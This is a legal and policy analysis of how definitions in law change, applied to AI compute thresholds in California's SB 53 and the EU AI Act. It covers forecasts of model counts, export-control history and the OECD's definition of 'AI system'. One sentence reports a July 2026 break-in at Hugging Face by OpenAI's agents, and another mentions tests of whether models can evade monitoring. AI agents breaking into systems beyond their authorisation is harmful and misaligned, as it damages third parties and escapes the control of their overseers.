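Under international law, the meaning of a treaty term can sometimes change over time. An 1858 treaty gave Nicaragua sovereignty over the San Juan River and Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate it "con objetos de comercio" (for the purposes of commerce). By the 2000s, Costa Rican boats were carrying tourists. Nicaragua argued that "commerce" meant trade in goods in 1858. Costa Rica said it covered almost any contact between people, including visits by officials who provided health care and education.

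In *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), the International Court of Justice rejected both readings. It set out a general presumption that parties who use a generic term in a treaty of very long or continuing duration intend its meaning to evolve. It therefore applied the present meaning of "commerce", so the commercial right covered boats with paying passengers, including tourists, but not boats that carried people free of charge or provided public services. The Court maintained that this respected the original bargain, because the states had agreed in 1858 to a word whose meaning could change. In earlier cases about other treaties, it had kept to the original meaning of terms such as "dispute".

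Opinio Juris' *Milanovic on the ICJ's Method of Treaty Interpretation* (2009) summarises the international lawyer Marko Milanovic's objection that the Court confused interpreting a treaty with applying it. If carrying people for money was already commerce in 1858, then tourist boats were only a new application of the term, and its meaning did not have to change. Judge Gilbert Guillaume reached the same result as the majority for different reasons. The presumption has nonetheless lasted, and in 2018 the UN's International Law Commission accepted that the parties to a treaty may be presumed to have intended a term to evolve.

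A permanent treaty on "advanced AI systems" that didn't define the term further would be a natural candidate for this presumption. Governments' duties might then grow without their signing anything new. If the treaty instead set a threshold of 10^26 operations, or lasted only five years, there would be much less basis for the presumption.

### When an ordinary word narrows its definition

Defining a term does not always displace its everyday meaning. After Carol Anne Bond learned that her husband had fathered a child with her closest friend, she spread irritant chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and door knob at least 24 times. The friend once suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and she received a six-year prison sentence on that and mail-theft charges. The statute, which implemented an arms-control treaty, covered any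 chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, unless the user had a peaceful purpose.

Those words, read literally, covered what Bond had done. The U.S. Supreme Court still ruled in her favour in *Bond v. United States* (2014), because local crime is normally a matter for the states and Congress had not clearly indicated that it wanted to take over such cases. According to the official summary, an ordinary speaker would not say her conduct involved a chemical weapon, and the Court thought it proper to consider a defined term's ordinary meaning when the breadth of the definition creates ambiguity. Justice Antonin Scalia thought the statute clearly covered her and would have struck it down instead. As the law firm Wiggin and Dana explains, he saw no reason to ask what "chemical weapon" ordinarily means when Congress had defined it. He had a point, since the ambiguity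 the majority found lay largely in the mismatch between the definition and the term's ordinary meaning.

*Bond* remains an exception. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Court unanimously followed a statute that defined "whistleblower" as someone who reports to the securities regulator. Paul Somers had complained only to his own managers, so he was not a whistleblower under that law, even though people might ordinarily call him one.

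If computing became so cheap that a university class could train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the students might argue that no ordinary speaker would call their model a frontier model. They would probably lose, because a number leaves little room for ambiguity and a California court applying a California statute would have no reason to worry about federal power over local matters. The argument would be stronger against a federal definition based on broad words such as "could contribute to serious harm", especially if the statute carried criminal penalties.

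### When an agency supplies the definition

Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors" and defined them partly by reference to a 1987 publication of the manufacturers' trade association. In 2010 the department issued a rule covering motors from 0.25 to 3 horsepower. The association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not "small" under the statute.

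In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. United States Department of Energy* (2011), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the department's rule by two votes to one. The court applied the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was reasonable. It found the definition ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it did not have to decide whose reading was better.

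*Loper Bright* (2024) abolished that second step. A court must now find the best reading of the statute for itself, giving the agency's view weight only to the extent that it is persuasive. *Legal Considerations* applies this to the motor case. Congress had told the department to set standards and testing requirements but had not expressly told it to define "small electric motor". If the dispute arose today, the department could still argue that Congress had implicitly given it that power, but it would be less likely to win. *Loper Bright* did not automatically undo the 2011 result, because the Supreme Court said it was not calling into question earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron*.

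*Loper Bright* also makes it harder for an agency to change its own definition. Under *Chevron*, an agency could move from one reasonable reading of an ambiguous term to another. *Loper Bright* quotes *Wisconsin Central* for the principle that a statute's meaning is fixed at enactment, and concludes that every statute has a single best meaning. The Court also gives particular weight to agency readings that date from soon after a statute's enactment and haven't changed since. An agency that revised its definition of "frontier model" every two years under an implied power would give up that advantage each time.

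Two gun cases show how courts can test an agency's new definition against the statute when they do not defer to the agency. The federal firearms bureau had told owners for years that many bump stocks, devices that help a rifle fire rapidly, were not machine guns. In 2018 it reversed itself and ordered owners to destroy or surrender them. The Supreme Court struck down the new classification in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) because a rifle with a bump stock did not meet the statute's test of firing more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". The bureau also changed its position on kits of gun parts, deciding to treat some of them as firearms. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Court upheld that decision against a challenge to the whole rule, because the statute already covered weapons that someone could readily convert to fire.

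Congress can avoid much of this uncertainty by giving an agency express power over a term's meaning. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023), in *Defining "Frontier AI"*, cite a pesticide law that lets the head of the Environmental Protection Agency declare an organism a "pest". But an express power can still be too narrow. An agency authorised only to update a compute threshold might be unable to replace it with a capability test when better algorithms made the threshold useless.

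Two constitutional limits apply even to broad powers. The nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. That requirement is usually easy to satisfy, and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) the Supreme Court declined to replace it with a stricter one. The major questions doctrine is the greater practical risk, because it requires clear authorisation before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical agency that has regulated models by compute for ten years and then adds a capability test to cover an important new kind of system. A sceptical court might decide that permission to update "technical conditions" did not clearly authorise the new test.

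### When the legislature adds duties

When a legislature amends a definition, courts have to decide which version applies to earlier events. The leading American case is *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). Barbara Landgraf sued over sexual harassment by a co-worker at a time when federal law did not allow compensatory damages for it. Congress added them while her appeal was pending, but the Supreme Court refused to apply the new law to harassment that predated it.

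Under *Landgraf*, a court first checks whether Congress has clearly said which events the new law covers. If it has not, the court asks whether applying the law would take away rights a party had when it acted, increase its liability for past conduct, or attach new duties to completed transactions. If so, the court presumes that the law does not apply to past events. The presumption does not apply to new rules about future conduct, and it is weaker for procedural changes.

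Suppose the developer of Model D from the previous section, which was trained with 8×10^25 operations, released it in January. In June Congress lowers a threshold in a federal law from 10^26 to 7×10^25. The law can require the developer to report incidents that happen from June onwards, but the developer should not owe a penalty for releasing the model without a safety report in January. The hard case is a duty to publish a report now about the January release. The developer would argue that the release was a completed transaction, and the government would answer that the developer is still offering the model to customers.

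The Supreme Court applied *Landgraf* to a change of definition in *Vartelas v. Holder* (2012). Before 1996, a permanent resident who returned to the United States from a short trip abroad did not legally make an "entry". Congress then replaced "entry" with a newly defined term, "admission", and treated returning residents with certain convictions as newcomers seeking admission. Panagis Vartelas had pleaded guilty to a counterfeiting offence in 1994 and travelled to Greece for a week in 2003. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the new rule did not apply to him. Although he travelled after the amendment, the Court treated his conviction as the relevant event, and the rule would have attached a new burden to a conviction that predated it.

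Congress can override the presumption against retroactivity by saying so clearly. In the same 1996 law, it widened the term "aggravated felony" and applied the new definition to convictions from before, on or after the date of the law. The Supreme Court later cited that wording as an example of language that is clear enough. An agency, by contrast, can't make a retroactive rule unless Congress has expressly given it that power, under *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988).

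### When the legislature takes duties away

Raising a threshold creates the opposite problem. At common law, repealing a statute wiped out any penalty that was not yet final, unless the legislature preserved it. Congress reversed this rule for federal law in 1871 with a general savings statute, now section 109 of title 1 of the US Code. It preserves any "penalty, forfeiture, or liability" already incurred unless the repealing law expressly provides otherwise. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court confirmed that "repeal" includes an amendment that only reduces a penalty, but also that Congress can displace the savings statute by clear implication.

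Under a federal law, a developer that reported an incident too late in March would therefore probably still owe the penalty after a higher threshold exempted its model in June. But the savings statute preserves the old law only to enforce liabilities already incurred, so it does not clearly continue to impose ongoing duties, such as keeping unredacted documents, on a developer that the new threshold exempts.

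The result is simpler when an agency changes a test but the statute above it stays the same. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the government prosecuted sellers for exceeding a wartime price ceiling that it had revoked before bringing the case. The Supreme Court let the prosecution proceed because the statute that made violations a crime was still in force. This favours the two-layer definition, because the duty remains in the statute when an agency replaces the lower layer.

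When one law borrows a definition from another, a later change to that definition can make it unclear what the borrowing law covers. *Brown v. United States* (2024) concerned a federal sentencing law that counted earlier state drug convictions if the drug was on a federal list. Congress had since narrowed the list's definition of marijuana to exclude hemp. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the list in force at the time of the state offence governed, so the old convictions still counted.

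*Repairing the Reference Canon* (Hartnett 2025) describes the usual distinction between a statute's references to general law and its references to a specific provision. Courts traditionally read a reference to general law as including later amendments, and a reference to a specific provision as fixed at the version in force when the legislature adopted the reference. If a state defines "frontier model" by citing a particular section of California's code, it could therefore keep the 10^26 threshold even after California abandons it.

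California's own rule is the most troublesome for SB 53. If an action rests entirely on a statute and no rights have vested, repealing the statute without a savings clause ends the action, even on appeal. In *Governing Board v. Mann* (1977), a school board wanted to dismiss a tenured teacher over a marijuana possession conviction. While the case was on appeal, the legislature barred public agencies from acting on such convictions after a set period, and the state supreme court held that the board had lost its power to dismiss him.

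A threshold increase could qualify as a repeal. Under section 9605 of California's Government Code, words that an amendment leaves out count as repealed when the amendment takes effect. The state's general savings provision, section 9608, protects criminal prosecutions, but SB 53 has only civil penalties. If legislators replaced 10^26 with 10^27 and added nothing else, the Attorney General could lose a pending suit over the late incident report described above.

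*Zipperer v. County of Santa Clara* (2005) comes close to that situation. A family sued the county because trees on county land shaded their solar panels, in violation of state law. The county then used an option in the statute to exempt itself, and the appeals court treated the exemption as a repeal that ended the claim. The prohibition remained in force for other landowners, just as SB 53 would remain in force for developers above the new threshold.

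The Attorney General could point out that California also presumes new laws are not retroactive, and that courts can find an intention to save old claims in an amendment's wording or history. In 2006 the state supreme court applied new limits on consumer lawsuits to pending cases, but on the ground that the limits only changed who could sue. *Mann* could still apply, but an amending bill can deal with it in a one-sentence savings clause.

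In Britain the default is reversed. Section 16 of the Interpretation Act 1978 preserves rights, obligations, liabilities and penalties that arose before a repeal, and any investigation or legal proceeding about them, unless the repealing Act shows a contrary intention. In *Director of Public Works v Ho Po Sang* (1961), a landlord in Hong Kong had applied for a certificate that would let him evict his tenants, but the government repealed the scheme before a final decision. The Privy Council, applying a similar provision, held that he had only a hope of a certificate, which the provision did not protect. By the same reasoning, a regulator could finish investigating a developer's past breach, but a developer halfway through an application for an exemption might have to start again.

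Under section 17, if Parliament repeals a provision and re-enacts it, with or without changes, references to the old provision in other laws become references to the new one. Anything done under the old provision also carries over if it could have been done under the new one. A safety framework filed under the old definition would therefore count under the new one, as long as the new law still called for one.

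### Legal certainty and legitimate expectations in the EU

The EU has no general savings statute. Its courts rely on the principle of legal certainty, which requires rules to be clear and their effects foreseeable, and on the protection of legitimate expectations. In *Racke* (1979) the Court of Justice held that a measure normally can't take effect before its publication, but may do so if its purpose requires it and the authorities respect the legitimate expectations of those affected. *Salumi* (1981) added that new procedural rules generally apply to pending cases, while new substantive rules don't apply to earlier situations unless their wording, aims or structure clearly indicate that they should.

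*Mulder* (1988) illustrates what counts as a legitimate expectation. A Dutch farmer had accepted a payment from the European Community to stop delivering milk for five years. During that time, the Community introduced production quotas based on how much each farmer had delivered in a particular year. He had delivered none that year, so he received no quota. The Court held that he could not expect to escape every new restriction, but that he could expect not to be penalised specifically for accepting the Community's offer. When the legislature then gave such farmers only 60 per cent of their old production, the Court struck that down too.

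Companies rarely win such cases merely because a rule has changed. The Court has said repeatedly that traders can't expect a situation to last if the institutions have discretion to alter it. The AI Act empowers the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold, so a provider with a model at 9×10^24 operations could hardly claim surprise if the Commission lowered it. The provider would have a better case if, for example, the Commission had encouraged it to submit its model for early testing and then used the test to impose a burden that other providers escaped. The legislature can provide broader protection by adding a transitional rule, as it did in the AI Act for systems already on the market.

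The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives an offender the benefit of a lighter penalty introduced after the offence. It is not settled whether a fine under the AI Act is criminal in nature, but if the Court decided that it was, a provider might claim that a later increase in the threshold had cancelled its fine.

*Paoletti* (2016) suggests one limit to that claim. Italian prosecutors had accused several people of helping Romanians enter Italy illegally before Romania joined the EU in 2007. By the time of the trial, Romanians were EU citizens and helping them enter was no longer an offence. The Court of Justice held that Italy could still punish the defendants, because Romania's accession had changed who counted as a foreigner from outside the EU but not the offence itself. If the Commission had raised the number, *Paoletti* would give it little help against a provider, since that would change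 the rule itself. But if a model merely dropped out of a relative category because stronger models had appeared, the provider's earlier breaches would look much more like the *Paoletti* defendants' conduct.

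## How fast a fixed number goes out of date

A threshold written into a statute stays the same until someone amends it, but the number of models above it can multiply. In 2020 developers trained two models with more than 10^23 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI systems. In 2023 they released more than 40, and by May 2025 the institute knew of at least 324. If a legislature had used 10^23 FLOP to define "the most powerful models" in 2020, the definition would have stopped singling them out within about three years.

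### Counting the models above 10^25

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reported, based on Epoch AI's database, that about 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. By mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33. Its researchers checked recent releases from seven developers with enough hardware for such training runs, then searched leaderboards and download rankings for models from less familiar companies.

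Where a developer had disclosed the model's size and training data, or its chips and training time, the researchers could calculate the compute fairly directly. Otherwise they mostly estimated it from test scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute was known. When they tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model estimated at 2×10^25 could therefore easily be below 10^25.

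Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, with 14 rated low-precision and ten speculative. It lists another 22 models that are probably below the threshold but might not be. Some of the 33 entries are legally questionable. The developer of Inflection-2 reported 1.0×10^25 operations, but the AI Act requires a figure "greater than" 10^25, so a model at exactly that figure would not qualify. The developer's statements about Inflection-2.5 implied only 8.4×10^24, but Epoch AI included it because it outperformed its predecessor. Epoch AI also included Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training.

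Counts also depend on how one defines a single model. Epoch AI does not count fine-tuned versions separately, so a regulator who treated each substantially modified version as a new model would get a higher total from the same releases. Epoch AI also cannot count models that companies have trained but kept private.

### Forecasts to 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how these numbers will grow. It projects the size of each year's largest training run from investment, chip performance per dollar and training length. It then assumes that other models will be spread out below the largest one much as they were between 2010 and 2024, samples models from that distribution, and counts how many exceed each threshold. In its middle scenario, the largest run's compute grows 4.6-fold a year and the yearly number of notable models grows by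 18 per cent. Models count as notable if, for example, they are highly cited, widely used or the best of their time.

Kumar and Manning (2025) made a similar forecast from the same database, using releases from 2017 to 2023 as historical data. They modelled scenarios for how future releases would be distributed across training run sizes and counted the models above each threshold. Their median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

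| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10 to 80 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

The ranges are not directly comparable, because Kumar and Manning give a 90 per cent interval, while the Epoch AI figures come from a conservative and an aggressive scenario. In the conservative scenario, investment stalls once the computing clusters already under construction are finished. In the aggressive one, a single cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030.

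The median forecasts are fairly close. Epoch AI expects about 80 models above 10^26 by 2028, and Kumar and Manning expect that many up to a year later. This agreement provides less support than it seems to, because both forecasts use the same data and assume that compute will stay divided between large and small models roughly as before. Epoch AI found that using the distribution from an atypical year could change its count by up to a factor of two.

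In both forecasts, each year adds more models to the count than the year before. Raising the threshold helps only for a while. If the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, that growth offsets a tenfold increase in the threshold in about 18 months. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, more than 100 models exceed 10^27 FLOP by 2030.

### What happened in 2026

The list from mid-2025 contained two models above 10^26, Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Public evidence for 2026 is less complete, and a full count would need figures that most companies keep secret. In September 2026, Epoch AI's online summary of key findings still listed Grok 4, at about 5×10^26, as the largest known training run. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, whereas the middle scenario had assumed growth. It also found that companies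 were withholding more details of their training, so part of the decline may be due to incomplete data.

Anthropic made a partial exception in December 2026. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, some considerably less (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report). These included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capability. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out that the figure includes the later stages of training, which California's statute also counts. Vladimir Nesov replied there that the largest Claude models could still have exceeded 10^26, since McCandlish had said only "most".

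The forecast of 30 models by the start of 2027 now looks high, though one company's disclosure isn't enough to be sure. Anthropic's figures are a bigger problem for the definition than for the forecast. If the company counts compute the way California's SB 53 does, most of its 2026 models were never "frontier models" under that law, which therefore did not require release reports for them.

### Capable models below the threshold

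Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If that amount falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C₀ operations today will slip below a threshold c after t years, where:

t = ln(C₀ / c) / ln(g)

Epoch AI gives a range of 1.8 to 5.3 for existing estimates of g, and 3 is near the middle on a multiplicative scale. Suppose a model has the abilities that a training run of 5×10^26 operations, the size of Grok 4's, produces today. If g is 3, another developer could match it with 10^26 operations after about a year and a half. If g is 5.3, that would take just under a year, and if g is 1.8, about two years and nine months. A legislature that amended its threshold every three years would be too late in all three cases.

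In practice, the gap can open sooner, because some developers use better methods than others. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, but according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people in the industry suspect that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that rival developers had made.

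Distilling a larger model into a smaller one can save more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it cuts the compute needed by up to a factor of ten, so a model distilled with 2×10^25 operations might perform like one trained from scratch with 2×10^26. They propose that regulators account for this when calculating a reused model's compute. They also estimate that expanding a smaller trained model into a larger one saves 20 to 76 per cent of the compute.

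A developer can also use less compute for training and more for answering, by having the model reason longer before it replies or produce many answers and choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer typically allows a hundredfold saving in training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) illustrates the same trade-off with 10^24 training operations and repeated sampling achieving what would otherwise take 10^26. The extra operations add to the cost of every use, so this is an expensive way to serve millions of customers, but misusing the model for a single difficult task costs much less.

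These estimates are rough. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the estimates rely on experiments designed for other purposes, and the savings can't simply be multiplied together. Still, even the tenfold saving would cut a model's compute from twice California's threshold to a fifth of it.

### Up or down?

People worried about the growing number of models above a threshold will want to raise it, while those worried about capable models below it will want to lower it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家. Adopting both proposals would roughly swap the EU and California thresholds.

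The disagreement is partly about the term's purpose. If "frontier model" means one of the few most advanced models, the threshold has to rise with the compute used in the largest training runs, which Epoch AI estimates has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If it means a model capable of causing a catastrophe, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, perhaps by a factor of three each year. At those rates, a threshold that starts at 10^26 would need to be 2.5×10^27 after two years for the first purpose and 1.1×10^25 for the second. A threshold left at 10^26 would suit neither purpose, and a legislature that never chose between them can't tell whether to raise or lower it.

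Anthropic's recommendation fits the second purpose reasonably well. The Biden administration introduced the 10^26 figure in an executive order in October 2023, so a cut to 10^25 in June 2026 is a reduction of about 2.4-fold a year, which is within the range of estimates for algorithmic progress. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it can't see their data to check.

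### Thresholds that follow the largest run

A relative threshold moves without anyone amending it. Kumar and Manning tested one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Because they don't forecast that count to accelerate, as they do for fixed thresholds, an agency could plan its staffing around it.

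Under a relative rule, general growth in computing doesn't increase the number of models an agency oversees, but that number can still rise if more companies stay close to the leader. Epoch AI modelled how many models each year would use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and its scenarios for 2030 range from 3 to 56.

Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run makes a developer's status depend on its competitors. If the largest run used 5×10^26 FLOP, the rule covers models above 5×10^25. Once a rival trains a model with 3×10^27, only models above 3×10^26 are covered. A developer planning a run of 10^26 can't know which threshold will apply when the run finishes, particularly if the rival keeps its compute secret.

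Whether an older model keeps its status depends on when the rule fixes that status. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) calls a model "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute at release, so later releases don't remove the label. A statute written that way would keep a developer's duties in force after bigger models appeared, while one that recalculated the ranking every day would end those duties, without a vote or an announcement, once the model dropped out of the top ten.

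A relative rule can also rank models by performance instead of compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as general-purpose ones whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. This would catch an efficiently trained model that a compute ranking missed. But it shares the main weakness of any relative rule when the aim is to prevent catastrophes. A model that could help someone build a weapon in 2026 will be just as useful for that purpose in 2028, when better models exist and the definition may no longer cover it.

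### Supercomputers and the MTOPS limit

American officials have spent decades revising a legal definition based on computing power. From the early 1990s, US export rules rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The rating combined the integer and floating-point operations a machine's processors could perform, adjusted for the length of the numbers they handled. In 1994 the government raised the supercomputer threshold from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS.

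The Clinton administration then divided countries into four tiers. Exporters needed a licence to send a computer to a third-tier country, such as China, India or Russia, if the computer's rating exceeded the limit for that type of buyer.

| President's announcement | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
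| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Each revision after 1995 changed a numerical limit but kept the same measure, and the August 2000 revision also removed the distinction between military and civilian buyers. Ordinary computers kept catching up with the limits, and in 1999 Apple ran a television advertisement boasting that its new desktop computer was powerful enough to fall under the export controls. The military limit rose 95-fold in a little over six years, roughly doubling every year. AI training compute has been growing much faster. At fivefold a year, a threshold would have to rise more than 15,000-fold in six years to keep pace.

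A 1997 law complicated the first of these increases. It required exporters to give the government ten days' notice before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. The President could raise that figure too, but had to report to Congress and wait 180 days. So for about six months after the 1999 change, an exporter could sell a 5,000-MTOPS machine to a military buyer without a licence but still had to give notice. Congress later shortened the wait to 60 days. In 2002, Congress's auditors complained that the White House had not properly justified the jump to 190,000 MTOPS.

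By then the measure itself was failing. Buyers could link many cheap computers into a powerful cluster, and the MTOPS rating was a poor guide to how well a modern machine would handle the scientific calculations that worried the government. In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced it with Adjusted Peak Performance, following an agreement among the countries that coordinate their export controls:

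APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is the peak rate at which each processor adds and multiplies floating-point numbers of at least 64 bits. W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. Vector processors perform one operation on many numbers at once, which suits scientific simulation. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, or trillions of weighted operations per second. If a vector machine and a non-vector machine can each perform a trillion such operations per second, the vector machine scores 0.9 and needs a licence, while the other scores 0.3 and does not. A limit on unweighted speed would have treated both machines the same, wherever it was set.

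The 2006 change replaced the proxy, but the purpose was still to keep weapons designers from obtaining powerful machines. The new measure also needed updating, and its limit has since risen to 70 weighted teraflops.

Exporters who already held licences had often accepted conditions, for example on who could use the computer. The Export Administration Regulations now expressly release an exporter from those conditions when the item no longer needs a licence, but the exporter remains responsible for any violation it committed before the requirement ended. The rule is the same whether officials raised the threshold or replaced the measure. A bare increase in California's threshold would leave open whether continuing duties end and whether liability for past breaches survives. An AI law might well keep continuing duties in force, because a duty to keep safety records may stay useful after the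 threshold changes, whereas a licence condition on a desktop-class computer soon becomes pointless.

### Compute as a first filter

The best case for keeping compute thresholds is as an initial filter. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), would use them to identify models for closer examination, and would base the choice of safety measures on that examination. *Beyond Training* stresses how much compute thresholds fail to capture after training ends, but still finds them useful for a first screening.

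But a filter has to be set low, because a dangerous model that it misses might never be tested, while a harmless model that it catches can be exempted after a later test. This favours 10^25 over 10^26, provided that developers can show that a model should be exempt. The AI Act's rebuttable presumption lets them do this. California's definition does not, so lowering its threshold alone would impose the full duties on every model it newly covered. A low filter also means more work for the regulator, which would have 165 models to sort through by the end of 2028 on Kumar and Manning's median estimate.

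Legislators tried two fixes in an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to *Legal Considerations*, the version that the state senate passed covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* likely to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The second criterion would have covered efficient models as algorithms improved. Legislators later dropped it and covered only models that used more than 10^26 operations *and* cost over $100 million to train, which would have excluded ordinary models as computing became cheaper. Each version accounted for only one of these changes, but a definition could account for both by combining a low compute filter with a capability test.

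Critics doubt that compute is suited to even this limited role. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* argues that a fixed 10^26 threshold will soon impose a "compliance tax" on models that pose no catastrophic risk, while other developers reach the same capabilities below it. It recommends that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation maintain a definition based on dangerous capabilities. McCandlish says that reliance on 10^26 alone left the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the scope of regulation. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no existing regime has an independent technical means of checking the compute that developers report.

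Replacing compute with another single number could be worse. In late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on a limit to pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with figures reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Lower loss is supposed to be better, but GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored only 137. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

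The difference comes largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Its importance also weakens the case for Heim and Koessler's recommendation to count only the compute used in pretraining, so that nobody has to recalculate the total after each round of fine-tuning. That was convenient in 2024, but it would now leave out much of what makes models capable. SB 53's count includes reinforcement learning, so it should stay useful for longer.

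Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including capability tests after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the company. But a developer cannot learn from any of these before training whether it will have extra duties, as it still can from a compute threshold. It therefore makes sense to use the threshold to start the examination early, and to let a regulator add models that fall below it. The AI Act gives the Commission that power, but nobody in California has it.

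## Revisions made in the OECD and the European Union

By late November 2026, the European Commission had not used its power to change the AI Act's 10^25 threshold. EU institutions have, however, revised or reinterpreted other AI terms, and they took the wording of the most basic term, "AI system", from the OECD, which cannot make law. A revision can disturb a duty only if the duty has begun to apply, so the timing of a revision matters as much as its wording.

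### The OECD's "AI system"

The 38 member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted a recommendation on AI in 2019 that defined "AI system", and they approved new wording for the definition in November 2023. The OECD's *What is AI?* explains that they defined a system instead of AI itself because a system is more tangible and easier to make policy about. Popular ideas of AI also keep changing. Many people once thought of software that reads printed text as AI and no longer do, although it still uses textbook AI methods.

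| Element | 2019 | November 2023 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Developers don't always state a system's objectives |
| Operation | "can" make its outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | To describe how people build AI systems as well as what the systems do |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus "content" | To name what generative AI produces |
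| Surroundings | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | Clarity |
| Change over time | Varying levels of autonomy | Varying levels of "autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems keep changing after release |

The change to objectives needs the most explanation. A self-driving car may follow the rule "if the traffic light is red, stop", which does not mention the designer's aims of obeying the law and avoiding accidents. The engineers of a language model trained to imitate human writing may not even know which objectives are implicit in its training data. Under the 2019 wording, a developer could have argued that such objectives were not "human-defined".

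"Infers" also has a wider sense than in engineering, where it usually means producing an output from an input after release. The OECD includes the building phase, in which a system derives a model from data, and systems that rely on knowledge supplied by people. For example, engineers gave the chess computer Deep Blue the rules of the game, which were enough for it to play legal moves, but its good moves came largely from reasoning about how a game might continue.

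"Adaptiveness" matters to regulators in practice. If a speech recognition system keeps adjusting to its user's voice, a test done before release may no longer describe it a year later.

The changes may have altered the definition's scope, although the OECD (2024) called them "proposed clarifications" that would keep the definition relevant and technically sound when it introduced its explanatory memorandum. That description is fair for the addition of "content", since a language model writes by predicting one fragment of text after another, and the 2019 wording already covered predictions. The description is harder to accept for "infers". A tax calculator whose programmers wrote every rule makes decisions for human-defined objectives, so on a literal reading it was an AI system in 2019. It arguably does not infer how to generate anything, so the 2023 wording may leave it out. The two definitions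 differ in meaning by Carnap's test of possible cases.

The OECD's recommendation isn't binding, so revising its definition didn't create or remove any legal duties. The OECD intends the definition to be inclusive and leaves governments to narrow it for particular uses.

### Copies, static references and moving references

A legislature that wants to use the OECD's definition can copy the words into its own law or refer to them. A copy stays the same when the OECD revises the original. A static reference has the same effect, because it adopts the wording as it stood on a particular date. A moving reference adopts the wording current when someone applies the law. Suppose a law enacted in 2020 applied to "AI systems as defined by the OECD". If a court read this as a static reference, the law would still cover the tax calculator today, but if the court read it as a moving reference, the calculator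 might have dropped out in November 2023 without any action by the legislature.

Moving references, which adopt an outside definition as it is updated, keep laws in different countries aligned, but they also let an outside body change who has duties under those laws. For this term, legislatures have mostly copied the definition's wording into their own laws instead.

| Law | Which OECD wording it follows |
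|---|---|
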